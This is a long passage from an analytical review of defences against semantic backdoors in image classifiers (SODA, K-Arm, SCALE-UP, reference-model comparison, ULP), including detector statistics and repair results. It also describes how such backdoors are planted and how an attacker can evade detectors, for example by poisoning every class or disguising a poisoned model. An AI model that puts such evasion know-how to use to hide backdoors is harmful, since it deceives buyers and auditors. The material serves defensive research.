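With 28 models, a J of 0.36 or more is significant at p < 0.05. K-Arm reaches this once, on standard CIFAR-10 models, and SCALE-UP reaches it five times. None of the Ex-Ray or DFTND results differ significantly from guessing.

K-Arm's 0.36 is weak evidence because it is one of six results. Coin tosses for six such pools would reach 0.36 at least once about 23% of the time.

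SCALE-UP's results need a larger correction. Berta and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest J on the same pool they were scoring, and with that much hindsight even useless scores look informative. If the scores put the 28 models in a purely random order, the chance that the best threshold gives a J of at least *k*/14 is

$$P = \binom{28}{14+k} \Big/ \binom{28}{14}$$

This gives a chance of 54% for a J of 0.21, 17% for 0.36, 7.7% for 0.43 and 3.0% for 0.50. Berta and colleagues also reported the best result from four ways of combining the scores, which could make each chance up to four times as high. So the 0.43 on CIFAR-10 is no longer significant, and the two values of 0.50, both from the same Imagenette pool, are doubtful. Most of the other SCALE-UP values are about what random scores would produce.

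The small pools also make it hard to prove that a detector is useless. One that classifies half of 28 models correctly has a measured J of 0.00, but its true J could be as high as about 0.33.

Berta and colleagues also tested detectors on 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models. They had trained some of the backdoors to be harder to detect. K-Arm again had a J of 0.00, and Ex-Ray had a J of −0.04 or 0.08, depending on the images it received.

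### How fair the comparison is

The comparison was uneven because Berta and colleagues fitted SCALE-UP's threshold to the pool but ran DFTND and K-Arm with their default settings. DFTND's default threshold was far too high for these models. K-Arm's published limit for TrojAI models is 300 pixels, which is 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image but 29% of a CIFAR-10 image. If that limit stayed the same, image size may explain some of K-Arm's errors on CIFAR-10.

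Both groups also had little reason to tune the older tools, because Harikumar and colleagues were presenting an attack and Berta and colleagues a competing detector. Berta and colleagues don't report running the same code on CIFAR-10 models with an ordinary patch as a control. If K-Arm detected those backdoors but missed the ones triggered by fruit, the type of trigger would clearly be the cause.

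Better settings might improve some of the detectors' results, but probably not enough to make the detectors reliable. They failed in two separate studies, on different trigger classes, and their designers had described the trigger as something added to a normal image. There is less evidence for faces, because Berta and colleagues report no results for any of these detectors on their VGGFace2 models.

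### What a "clean" verdict is worth

When J is 0, a detector passes poisoned and clean models at the same rate, so its verdict gives no information. If 1% of the models on the market have an OOD-class backdoor, then 1% of the models that pass have one too. If K-Arm's J of 0.36 were real and its error rate were the same for clean and poisoned models, a pass would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%, but it would still be a poor basis for trusting a supplier.

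A clean result from these detectors is much more useful for patch triggers than for semantic ones. A supplier who can plant a backdoor triggered by fruit can also plant one triggered by a yellow square, and may prefer the square because he controls exactly when it appears. Neural Cleanse and K-Arm have good records against small patches, and Berta and colleagues suggest using such tools alongside a test for semantic backdoors. An evaluator should record a clean result as "no small patch found", together with the largest patch the tool can detect at that image size.

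## Detecting and removing the backdoor by neuron analysis

Patch detectors search for something to add to an image. Sun and colleagues look inside the network instead. If a network labels green cars "frog", they reason, the neurons that respond to "green" and "wheels" must together be raising the score for "frog". A defender might notice that connection without having a picture of a green car. They call their method SODA, for Semantic BackdOor Detection and MitigAtion, and to their knowledge it was the first defence designed for semantic backdoors. (SoDa, with a small d, is an attack on federated learning.)

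The defender needs full access to the network, so SODA can't test a model available only through a web service. The defender also needs some correctly labelled normal images, which amounted to 5% of the training set in the experiments, but no trigger images.

### Finding the target class

The defender picks a neuron *x* in a late layer, runs normal images through the network, and replaces the neuron's value with a different one. The causal attribution of the neuron to class *c* is the resulting change in that class's average score *y*<sub>*c*</sub>:

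$$\mathrm{CA}_c(x) = \big|\,E[y_c] - E[y_c \mid do(x = x')]\,\big|, \qquad x' = ax + b$$

The *do* means the defender sets the value by hand instead of letting the network compute it. Sun and colleagues set *a* and *b* to 1, so every value goes up by 1. The added constant matters because a neuron that responds to the trigger may be at 0 on all normal images, and multiplication alone would leave it at 0. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the group's earlier method, which takes much longer because it has to try many values for each neuron.

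To check that causal attribution finds the right neurons, Sun and colleagues used the trigger images of 14 poisoned networks to identify the neurons that stood out only on those images. Causal attribution, computed from clean images alone, found 90.3% of them. It also flagged 26.7% of the neurons that stood out only on clean images, so its results include some false positives.

Each class now has a profile, with one attribution per neuron. The defender calculates the correlation between each class's profile and the average profile of the other classes. The defender reports a class as the target if its correlation is unusually low, with an anomaly index above 2, as in Neural Cleanse. Such a low correlation suggests that unusual neurons drive that class. If no class meets this threshold, the defender reports the model as clean.

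When the chosen neurons feed directly into a linear output layer, raising a neuron by 1 changes a class score by exactly the weight that connects the two, whatever the image shows. This step therefore amounts to comparing the rows of the last weight matrix, ignoring the signs of the weights.

### The blue 8

Sun and colleagues demonstrate the method on their digit classifier, the one that labels an 8 on a blue background "3".

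| Digit | Correlation with the other classes' profiles | Average score for "3" on clean images of this digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −1.37 |
| 1 | 0.64 | −2.12 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.45 | – |
| 4 | 0.71 | −2.55 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 0.67 | −2.27 |
| 7 | 0.74 | −0.29 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 0.66 | −1.11 |

The 3 clearly has the lowest correlation. Its anomaly index, computed with the Neural Cleanse formula, is about 4.4, and the next highest is about 1.5, for the 8.

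SODA uses the scores in the last column to find the victim class, whose images the attacker wants misclassified. Sun and colleagues expect ordinary images of the victim class to score fairly high for the target too, because the network has learned to treat some of their normal features, such as the shape of an 8, as evidence for "3". The 8 does have the highest score, but the 5 is close. The 8's index is only about 1.6 by the same formula, so SODA apparently applies a looser rule here. Classes that look alike can also produce high scores, so when several candidates remain, SODA discards those where the resemblance holds in both directions.

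### Removing it

The defender next tries to reconstruct trigger images. Starting from a clean image *i* of an 8, an optimiser changes the pixels to raise the score of the target class *t*, with a penalty on large pixel values:

$$\max_i \; y_t(i) - \lambda \lVert i \rVert_2^2$$

The hope is that the 8 will gradually acquire whatever feature sets off the backdoor. Sun and colleagues make 100 such images, label them "8", and train the network on them together with the clean images for at most five passes. The loss is

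$$L = \ell(\text{clean and reconstructed images},\, c) - \alpha\,\ell(\text{reconstructed images},\, t)$$

where ℓ is the usual classification error and *c* is the correct label, which for a reconstructed image is the label it had before the optimiser changed it. The second term rewards the network for not calling the reconstructed images "3". Training changes only the weights on paths through the suspect neurons, in order to leave normal behaviour alone. In the digit classifier, ASR fell to 0% and accuracy to 97.5%.

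### Results on 21 networks

Sun and colleagues trained 14 poisoned and seven clean networks on six datasets. SODA flagged all 14 poisoned networks, identified the correct victim and target class in each, and flagged none of the clean ones. Detection took at most three minutes per network. The table shows one of the two triggers for each dataset.

| Dataset | Trigger and false label | ASR before and after repair | Accuracy before and after repair |
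|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Green car, "frog" | 100%, 0% | 84.7%, 82.8% |
| German traffic signs | "Turn left" on a dark background, "20 km/h" | 96.7%, 0% | 97.7%, 97.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | T-shirt with horizontal stripes, "pullover" | 94.4%, 0% | 91.2%, 90.0% |
| MNIST-M (coloured digits) | 8 on blue, "3" | 98.3%, 0% | 98.2%, 97.5% |
| Sign-language letters | A in good light, "E" | 100%, 0% | 99.9%, 95.7% |
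| Caltech-101 (objects) | Black-and-white brain, "Garfield" | 100%, 0% | 83.3%, 80.9% |

The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 14 poisoned networks. Accuracy fell by about two percentage points on average and by at most 4.9 points, in a larger CIFAR-10 network with the green-car backdoor.

These results are very good, but the test was small. The method raised no false alarms on seven clean networks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The repair figures for the green cars may also rest on only seven test images, since the ASRs that Sun and colleagues report for competing repair methods change in steps of one seventh. Zero successful attacks out of seven is compatible with a backdoor that still works a third of the time. The digit example seems to have had 59 test images, and zero out of 59 makes a remaining ASR above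 5% unlikely.

The older detectors did much worse on the same networks. Neural Cleanse flagged only one poisoned network, for which it identified the wrong target class, and three clean ones. K-Arm missed seven poisoned networks and flagged three clean ones. Ex-Ray did better, giving nine poisoned networks a backdoor probability above 60% and every clean network one below 50%. With a cut-off at 50%, its Youden's J is 0.64, compared with 0.21 at best on the OOD backdoors of Berta and colleagues. The datasets differ, but the gap between these scores is a reason not to assume that a detector's results on green cars carry over to fruit.

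Sun and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector, SODA, by retraining the digit classifier with a penalty that makes the last-layer activity of different images more alike. SODA missed the backdoor only when the penalty was so strong that accuracy fell to 21% or less. But the penalty acts on how neurons respond to images, not on how they contribute to classes, which is what SODA compares. An attacker who knows the method could directly penalise the low correlation that SODA relies on, which Sun and colleagues don't report trying.

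### A fruit has no victim class

Sun and colleagues designed SODA for "double-targeted" backdoors, in which the model labels images from one listed class as another. A pear or a stranger belongs to no listed class, so SODA has no victim class to find.

Finding the target class doesn't depend on a victim, so that step could still work. Suppose a neuron responds to fruit and to nothing in the normal data, and the network initially gives a pear a probability of 0.1 for each of the ten classes. The gradient for the neuron's weight to class *i* is proportional to *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, which is −0.9 for "horse" and 0.1 for each other class. The weight to "horse" therefore changes nine times as much as any other, so the profile of "horse" should look different.

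The later steps have a bigger problem. A defender who looks for a normal class with a high score for "horse" will probably find something like "deer", because deer resemble horses. The reconstruction then starts from a deer, and the optimiser may only make it more horse-like. Training the network to label the result "deer" might sharpen the distinction between the two animals without affecting how it classifies a pear.

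Even after a successful repair, the classifier has no correct label for the trigger images, because they belong to none of its classes. Suppose a poisoned face classifier identifies a stranger as Anna, an employee. After the repair, it might identify him as Ben, another employee. The measured ASR would then be 0%, although the stranger still passes for an employee. Evaluations of repaired models should therefore record which labels the trigger images receive, as well as how many still receive the attacker's target label.

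### The 2026 retest

Berta and colleagues ran SODA on their CIFAR-10 pools. They used only its yes-or-no verdict, so it didn't have to name the right classes. These are the values of J for models with standard training and with two strengths of adversarial training (on images altered by up to 4 or 8 units per pixel):

| Poisoned classes per model | Standard | 4 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
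| One | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| All ten | 0.14 | – | 0.21 |

With one poisoned class, the first two results are no better than guessing. The 0.64 corresponds to 23 correct verdicts out of 28, and guessing would do this well about once in 2,000 tries. Berta and colleagues report the best of several settings recommended in SODA's code, which makes SODA look slightly better than it is, but hardly enough to explain the 0.64.

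They don't explain why SODA did so much better on the most strongly trained models. Perhaps such training makes a network less likely to rely on many faint cues, which concentrates the trigger's effect in fewer neurons. The two adversarially trained pools also used a million computer-generated images each, but SODA failed on the pool with 4 units, so those images alone can't be the reason. A buyer who receives a finished model with standard training can't benefit from this improvement.

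The missing victim class may not fully explain the 0.07, even though SODA made no mistakes when Sun and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and the same 18-layer architecture. They had only three such networks, with accuracies of 85% to 88%, whereas the models of Berta and colleagues reached about 94%. J also doesn't show whether SODA missed poisoned models or flagged clean ones. If it flagged many clean ones, the trigger can't be the cause. A test on green cars with the newer training setup would help to settle this, but Berta and colleagues report none. They also give no SODA results for their VGGFace2 models, so there is no evidence on strangers' faces.

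### When every class is poisoned

SODA looks for one class that differs from the rest, so an attacker can defeat it by making every class unusual in the same way. In the digit example, the 3 stood out because its correlation was 0.45 while the median was 0.68. If poisoning had lowered all ten correlations to about 0.45, the median would also be about 0.45, and no class would have a high anomaly index.

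Berta and colleagues gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own trigger class. On the most strongly trained models, SODA's J fell from 0.64 to 0.21, which is no longer distinguishable from guessing. Both tests used the same clean models, so if the settings were also the same, SODA flagged six fewer of the 14 poisoned models. The attack takes little effort for a supplier who controls training, but it changes the model more, which other kinds of detector could pick up.

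### What is known about repair

Neither group tested SODA's repair step on an OOD trigger class. Berta and colleagues wanted to know whether a supplier had cheated, so they needed only detection. The 0% result in the original experiments therefore applies only to rare features of listed classes, such as the colour of a car.

*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair method that fine-tunes a poisoned network on clean images and penalises changes that move an image's internal representation from its own class towards the target class. The paper calls this the first defence against semantic attacks, although SODA came out a year earlier. In a face classifier for ten celebrities with sunglasses as the trigger, the method reduced ASR from 86.2% to 5.0%, but accuracy also fell from 93.3% to 71.7%. The other face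 triggers, tattoos and masks, came from Snapchat filters. Like SODA, the method assumes that a trigger image has a proper class to return to. The basic version also relies on Neural Cleanse to find the target class, which Neural Cleanse never did correctly in the OOD models of Harikumar and her co-authors. Another version avoids this by treating each class as the target in turn.

A low ASR after repair may not mean that the backdoor is gone. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how a known trigger shifts a network's internal features, then searched for other small changes to an image that cause a similar shift. After several defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance level, these alternatives still worked more than 90% of the time. The tests covered patches and other alterations of normal images, but no semantic triggers.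 Some of the alternatives may be ordinary adversarial examples, which fool clean models too, and a standard adversarial attack found changes that worked about as well.

With an OOD trigger class, an attacker may not need to compute an alternative trigger, because the model often assigns unrelated images to the poisoned class as well. If a repair stops a model from labelling pears "horse", the evaluator should also test it on mushrooms, chairs and other objects not used in the repair, and compare the results with those of clean models.

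## Testing a supplier's model against clean and poisoned reference models

The detectors in the last two sections examine a finished model whose training history is unknown. An evaluator who chooses the supplier's training data has more information. Berta and colleagues propose that a consumer protection authority pose as an ordinary customer, order a model from a company that trains models for others, and examine the result. Because the authority supplies the data and the training instructions, it can train its own model in the same way and compare the two.

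Two honest training runs produce different weights, because parallel processors don't always do the arithmetic in the same order and the rounding errors add up. A supplier can't reproduce a run exactly, or can do so only with great effort, so the authority can't simply require the delivered weights to be identical to its own. A dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor within the differences this allows. The authority therefore has to find out how much clean models normally differ from each other.

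### The procedure

1. The authority picks a dataset, an architecture and a complete training recipe, and keeps this test task secret.
2. On its own computers, it trains a small number of clean models that differ only in their random seeds.
3. It trains the same number of poisoned models, adding an OOD class of its choice under one label in each.
4. It orders the same model from the supplier, through a subcontractor if its own name would reveal the test.
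5. It measures the distance from the delivered model to each of its clean models. The median of these distances is the delivered model's score.
6. It classifies the model as poisoned if the score is above a threshold.

In symbols, the score of a model with weights θ is

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}\{\,d(\theta,\theta_i) : \theta_i \text{ is a clean reference model}\,\}$$

where *d* is the distance between two models. The median limits the influence of one unusual reference model. If the distances to five clean models are 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20, the score is 0.05, while the average would be 0.08.

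The authority sets the threshold by scoring its own models, which it knows to be clean or poisoned, and choosing the value that gives the highest Youden's J. Suppose its clean models score between 0.03 and 0.06 and its poisoned ones between 0.10 and 0.25. Any threshold between 0.06 and 0.10 separates them perfectly, and the authority uses the midpoint, 0.08. If several ranges do equally well, it uses the highest one, which flags the fewest models.

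The authority uses the poisoned models only to help set the threshold, not to compute the score, so it doesn't have to guess the supplier's trigger class. It only needs its own backdoors to move a model about as far from the clean ones as the supplier's backdoor would. In the experiments, Berta and colleagues chose the trigger classes at random and treated each model in turn as the supplier's.

### The distance between two models

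To compare two models, the authority runs the same images through both, computes a distance for each image, and summarises those distances in one number. Berta and colleagues tried five sets of images, five distances and four ways of summarising the distances. The most reliable distance was the cosine distance between the two models' logits, which is one minus their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The distance between two face embeddings is calculated in the same way.

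Suppose there are three classes and two clean models give an image the logits (1, 2, 0) and (1.2, 1.8, 0.1). The dot product is 4.8 and the product of the lengths is about 4.84, so the cosine distance between them is 0.009. If a poisoned model gives the same image the logits (6, 0, 1), its distance from the first clean model is 0.56.

Logits also contain differences that are hard to see in probabilities. Models with logits (10, 0, 0) and (10, 3, −3) both give the first class a probability above 99.9%, but the cosine distance between their logits is 0.08. These differences are useful because clean and poisoned models usually give a normal image the same label. Cosine distance also ignores overall scale, so doubling every logit makes a model more confident but leaves it at a distance of 0 from the original.

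The best summary overall was the standard deviation of the distances. Berta and colleagues chose it because it worked well and don't explain why, but an invented example suggests a reason. It shows three ways in which a delivered model might differ from a clean one over 100 images:

| Distances over 100 images | Average | Median | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 on every image | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0 |
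| 0.56 on one image, 0.009 on the others | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.56 | 0.055 |
| 0.56 on ten images, 0.009 on the others | 0.064 | 0.009 | 0.56 | 0.165 |

The first row might be a clean model that differs slightly on every image, and the second a clean model that differs strongly on one image by chance. The third might be a model with a backdoor in one of ten classes, if some of the images trigger it. The average can't separate the first row from the third, and neither the median nor the maximum can separate the second from the third. The standard deviation separates all three because it is high when the models agree on most images and disagree strongly on a few.

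### Five sets of images

| Set | Where the images come from |
|---|---|
| Training images | The data that the authority gave the supplier |
| Test images | Normal images that no model trained on |
| Adversarial images | Test images, altered to make the model fail |
| Inverted images | Images generated from the model under test |
| Noise | Pixels with random values |

Training and test images are already available, but neither set contains the trigger class. In the earlier two-feature example, poisoning did not change the logits of normal images, so comparing models on those images would have shown no difference. Real networks, however, use many of the same features for fruit and for animals, so learning to label fruit "horse" probably also shifts the logits of trucks and birds slightly. The cosine distance can detect this shift even when no label changes.

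The authority makes the adversarial images by changing each test image in ten small steps, each of which makes the correct label less likely. In total, each pixel value changes by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These images lie near the borders between classes, where small differences between models have larger effects.

Noise gave the worst results in almost every test. It is easy to generate and certainly out of distribution, but it has little in common with a photograph of a pear.

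### Generating images by model inversion

The ideal comparison would use pictures of the supplier's trigger class, which the authority doesn't have. The authority can try to recover them from the model by model inversion. For each class, it searches for images that the model confidently assigns to the class although they differ from its normal members. A clean model should have few such images that other clean models label differently, but in a poisoned model the images of the trigger class meet all these conditions.

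The search has two steps. The first works on the features *h*, the values in the last layer before the logits. The authority takes a training image of class *y*, for example a horse, and computes its features *h*. An optimiser then looks for other features ĥ that still give "horse" a high probability but point in a different direction:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat h}\,\big[\,\gamma \cos(h,\hat h) - p_y(\hat h)\,\big]$$

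The cosine is high when the new features resemble those of the real horse, and *p*<sub>*y*</sub> is the probability of "horse". Berta and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so differing from the real horse counts for less than activating the class.

The two-feature example shows what this can find. A normal member of class A has the features (2, 0). The features (−1, 4) point away from it, yet the poisoned model computes logits of 3 and −3 for them and gives A a probability of 0.998. The clean model computes logits of −1 and 1 and gives A a probability of only 0.12, so a search on the clean model would not settle there. The two models' logits point in opposite directions, so the cosine distance between them is 2, the largest possible.

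In the second step, the optimiser looks for an image that has the features *h*\*. If it changed the pixels directly, it would often end up with meaningless speckle. Instead, a small generator network *g* draws the image, and the optimiser adjusts the generator's weights:

$$\max_g\,\big[\,\gamma \cos(h(g),h^*) + p_y(g)\,\big]$$

Here *h*(*g*) is the features that the model under test computes for the generated image, and *p*<sub>*y*</sub>(*g*) is the probability it gives class *y*. The generator's structure makes realistic images easier to produce than speckle. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the authority keeps the image if the model gives class *y* a probability of at least 0.5, and otherwise starts again from another training image. It makes ten images per class, for a total of 100 on CIFAR-10.

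Berta and colleagues show images generated for the "horse" class of a CIFAR-10 model that labels fruit and vegetables "horse". The images look like fruit, although the procedure used no pictures of fruit and no hint that fruit was the trigger. A person can therefore use such images, in addition to the score, to guess what the trigger might be. However, this is a single example from a model with adversarial training, and the resemblance to fruit is judged by eye.

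### Why the authority should ask for adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the normal training images with adversarial examples, altered just enough to make the model fail, and keeps the correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \;\max_{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(\hat x,\theta),\,y\big)$$

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging version x̂ of each image *x*, with no pixel value changed by more than ε. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ so that the model classifies x̂ correctly. Berta and colleagues set ε to 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

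Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on normal images, so many customers wouldn't want one. That doesn't matter to an authority, since nobody will ever use the model. The authority can therefore require adversarial training in its recipe. A supplier who ignores this requirement delivers a model that differs from the references and is more likely to attract attention.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) offers some evidence on why adversarial training might help. The researchers changed an image of one class until a network's features for it matched those of an image from another class. With two standard ImageNet networks, the result looked almost the same as the starting image. With adversarially trained networks, recognisable parts of the second image appeared, such as the fins of a fish. When other networks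 were shown such images, they agreed more with each other the more strongly they had been adversarially trained. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) also supports this, reporting that adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 tended to ignore the same changes to an image, even when their architectures differed.

If clean models resemble each other more closely, a poisoned one should be easier to spot. But Klabunde and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks assign the same label to ordinary images less often, so their work doesn't readily explain why comparing models on test images should also work better. The networks' logits could still become more alike even if their labels don't, but nobody has checked this for the models of Berta and colleagues.

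### Results on animals and everyday objects

These values of J are for pools of 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. They use the cosine distance between logits, summarized by the standard deviation.

| Images | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, 4 units | CIFAR-10, 8 units | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, 4 units | Imagenette, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
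| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

With test or adversarial images, the method made no mistakes on three of the four adversarially trained pools under at least one of the two limits. Of the other detectors compared, only ModelDiff came close, and Berta and colleagues had used it as an alternative distance in their own procedure.

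They chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after comparing 100 combinations on four of the six pools, which makes some of the values for those four look better than they are. On the other two pools, CIFAR-10 at 4 units and Imagenette at 8, J with test images was 1.00 and 0.86. The choice of settings can't have inflated these two values because it didn't use those pools.

The evidence for adversarial training is weaker than the evidence for the method as a whole. With test images, adversarial training raised J from 0.86 to 1.00 in three pools out of four, a difference of two models out of 28 each time. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models also had far more data, including extra computer-generated images for the trigger classes, which may have made the backdoors easier to find. The Imagenette models had no extra data, and J still rose at 4 units, though not at 8.

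Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built *ModelDiff* for a different purpose, to find out whether someone had copied or adapted another company's model. They make an adversarial version of each of 100 normal images and measure how far a model's output moves between the two versions. Two models count as related if the cosine similarity of their lists of 100 distances is higher than for any of several unrelated reference models. The method correctly identified 91.7% of 144 pairs of related models, but it failed on all 12 models trained only on another model's answers.

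Li and colleagues chose adversarial images because unrelated models respond to them differently, even when they do the same task. That is a drawback here, because two clean models from separate training runs should look alike. This may explain why ModelDiff did poorly on standard Imagenette models, at 0.29, and much better on adversarially trained ones.

Berta and colleagues also varied the architecture on CIFAR-10 and trained models on Imagewoof, a dataset of dog breeds. They used standard training for all these models.

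| Images | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Imagewoof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Adversarial | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Inverted | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Training | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Noise | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

For every architecture, at least one set of images gave a J above 0.9, so the method doesn't depend on ResNet-18. But the best set changes from column to column, and the method nearly failed with inverted images on ConvNeXt. Imagewoof was harder, and test images did much worse there than on Imagenette. Clean models that confuse similar breeds may differ so much from each other that a small shift caused by the poison is hard to detect, although the results don't show this directly.

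An authority can allow for these differences because it knows which of its own models are clean. It can try all five sets on its models and choose one before the supplier's model arrives. It can also abandon a dataset or an architecture on which the method does badly.

Berta and colleagues also trained 50 clean and 50 poisoned Imagenette models, set aside ten of each for testing, and calibrated the method on pools of different sizes drawn from the rest. Adding reference models brought little improvement beyond the smallest pools. Poisoning all ten classes defeats SODA but makes detection easier for this method, presumably because ten backdoors change a model more than one does. J was 1.00 with every set except noise, both with standard training and at 8 units.

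### Results on faces

For a face classifier, the relevant results are those on VGGFace2, where the models distinguish 100 people and the trigger is a stranger.

| Images | J | Correct decisions out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.71 | 24 |
| Test | 0.50 | 21 |
| Adversarial | 0.36 | 19 |
| Inverted | 0.07 | 15 |
| Noise | −0.43 | 8 |

Berta and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with inverted images, but this combination is untested on faces because the face models had only standard training. On those models, inverted images did no better than guessing.

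With training images, the method is clearly better than guessing. Chance would produce at least 24 correct decisions out of 28 about once in 11,000 tries, and picking the best of five sets doesn't change that much. But four wrong verdicts are a lot for an authority that wants to accuse someone. The true J is also very uncertain and could be as low as 0.40.

When scores carry no information, calibrating on the other 27 models tends to put the threshold slightly on the wrong side for the one left out, so J often falls below 0. The negative value for noise is therefore not a reason for the authority to reverse the verdicts.

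Berta and colleagues suggest that the lack of adversarial training may explain why inversion failed, and call for further study. It can't be the whole explanation, since inverted images reached 0.86 and 0.79 on standard CIFAR-10 and Imagenette models. The trigger may matter too. If a model labels an image "horse" and it doesn't look like a horse, it may well be a fruit, because the model contains little else that fits that description. But a face classifier could label many images "Anna" that don't look like her, including odd mixtures of other enrolled faces as well as the stranger. If that is the problem, adversarial training alone might not solve it, and testing this would require training another 28 face models.

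It is also unclear why training images, one of the weaker sets elsewhere, did best on faces. The face data has about eight times as many training images as test images, which could make the standard deviation more stable. But CIFAR-10 also has more training images than test images, and its training images usually did no better.

### A mixed test, and a detector that learns from examples

If a supplier trains its model to resemble a clean one, test images are less likely to reveal the backdoor. Berta and colleagues therefore recommend inverted images, even though test images did better on ordinary poisoned models. Removing either the generator network or the separate search for features almost always made inversion work less well on these disguised models.

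A more realistic trial used 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models, all adversarially trained. Fifteen of the poisoned models were disguised, and every disguised backdoor still worked at least a quarter of the time. The authority's pool held 90 clean models and 90 poisoned ones, some of them disguised. To test a smaller pool, the researchers also drew 28 models from it at random, 500 times, and averaged the results.

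| Method | J, 28 reference models | J, 180 reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on inverted images | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Distance on test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| ULP | – | 0.28 |

A J of 0.72 means 43 correct decisions out of 50, and 0.48 means 37. With 50 models, the true value behind the 0.72 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.85. Inversion probably helps against disguised backdoors, but an authority would still misjudge about one model in seven.

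*Universal Litmus Patterns* (ULP; Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of pool to learn what distinguishes poisoned models, instead of measuring a distance chosen in advance. It runs up to ten images through every model in the pool. A simple classifier takes all of a model's logits (100 numbers for ten images and ten classes) and predicts whether the model is poisoned. Training adjusts the classifier and the images' pixels together until clean and poisoned models give different outputs for the images. Testing a new model then takes a fraction of a second.

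The method did very well on patch triggers. Kolouri and colleagues report its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, as close to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on Tiny-ImageNet. Noise images that had not been optimised reached at most 0.68 and 0.61 respectively, so most of the performance comes from optimising the images.

ULP's 0.28 in the mixed test is only just better than guessing, but it had far fewer training models than in its original experiments. Kolouri and colleagues used 800 for CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 for the other large datasets, compared with 180 here. Those experiments also used different patches in the training and test models, so Berta and colleagues aren't quite right that ULP assumes the same trigger in both. However, all the triggers were small patches, and a collection of patch-like shapes can cover a new patch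 much more easily than pictures of one foreign class can cover another. At 0.28, ULP isn't a practical alternative with a pool of this size. Whether it would catch up with 1,000 models is an open question.

### Cost, and who can use the method

Berta and colleagues estimate that the test takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one model. This roughly matches the arithmetic for 28 reference models. In adversarial training, each step of the search for a damaging image takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. With three steps per image, as in the pools at 4 units, one run takes about as much compute as four normal ones, and 28 × 4 = 112. With the ten steps used at 8 units, the total would be about 300. The authority also has to pay people who know how to design the pool.

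The tester can reuse the pool of reference models for any number of suppliers as long as the test task stays secret, because a supplier who recognises the task can deliver a clean model. A clean verdict is therefore evidence about one order only, and the next customer's model may still have a backdoor. Publicly announcing such tests, as Berta and colleagues advise, may do more to discourage suppliers from planting backdoors than any single verdict.

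The method makes less sense for a buyer, because a company that has trained 14 clean models to check the one it ordered could use any of those instead. It suits an organisation that wants to judge suppliers on behalf of many customers, and it requires a supplier who trains on the customer's data with a recipe the customer can find out. It can't test a ready-made model that the supplier trained on private data, because the organisation can't build the reference pool without that data. Finished face-recognition products will often be models of this kind.

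A client without trusted computers could compare models from several suppliers. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, divide a training run into short stretches. One supplier trains the whole model, and for some stretches the client has other suppliers train from the same starting weights. Honest suppliers should return similar models because the models have little time to diverge in each stretch, so the client looks for a tight cluster of models and checks whether the main supplier's model belongs to it. With eight honest and eight malicious suppliers, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones.

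The client can save a lot of training by having other suppliers repeat only part of the run. If a CIFAR-10 training run is divided into 45 stretches, having two other suppliers repeat one stretch adds about 4% to the total training. The client then has only a 1 in 45 chance of catching a supplier who cheats in a single stretch, though later training may erase a backdoor planted so briefly. Repeating every stretch guarantees that the client checks the one where the supplier cheated, but it triples the training. The method fails if the malicious suppliers cooperate. The attacks that Jia and colleagues tested all alter an ordinary image or text, so their results don't show how well the method would detect a backdoor triggered by fruit or a stranger's face. *Lie Detector* (2025) needs only two independent suppliers, who train on the same task, and looks for inconsistencies between their models'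 outputs.

### Alarms without a backdoor

A model can be far from the clean models for reasons other than poisoning. A supplier might stop training early to save money, or carelessly use the wrong settings, and the method could easily flag the result. Berta and colleagues reply that such practices harm customers too, so it is no great loss if the test catches them. That is reasonable for quality control, but to accuse a supplier of sabotage, the authority has to prove what caused the distance.

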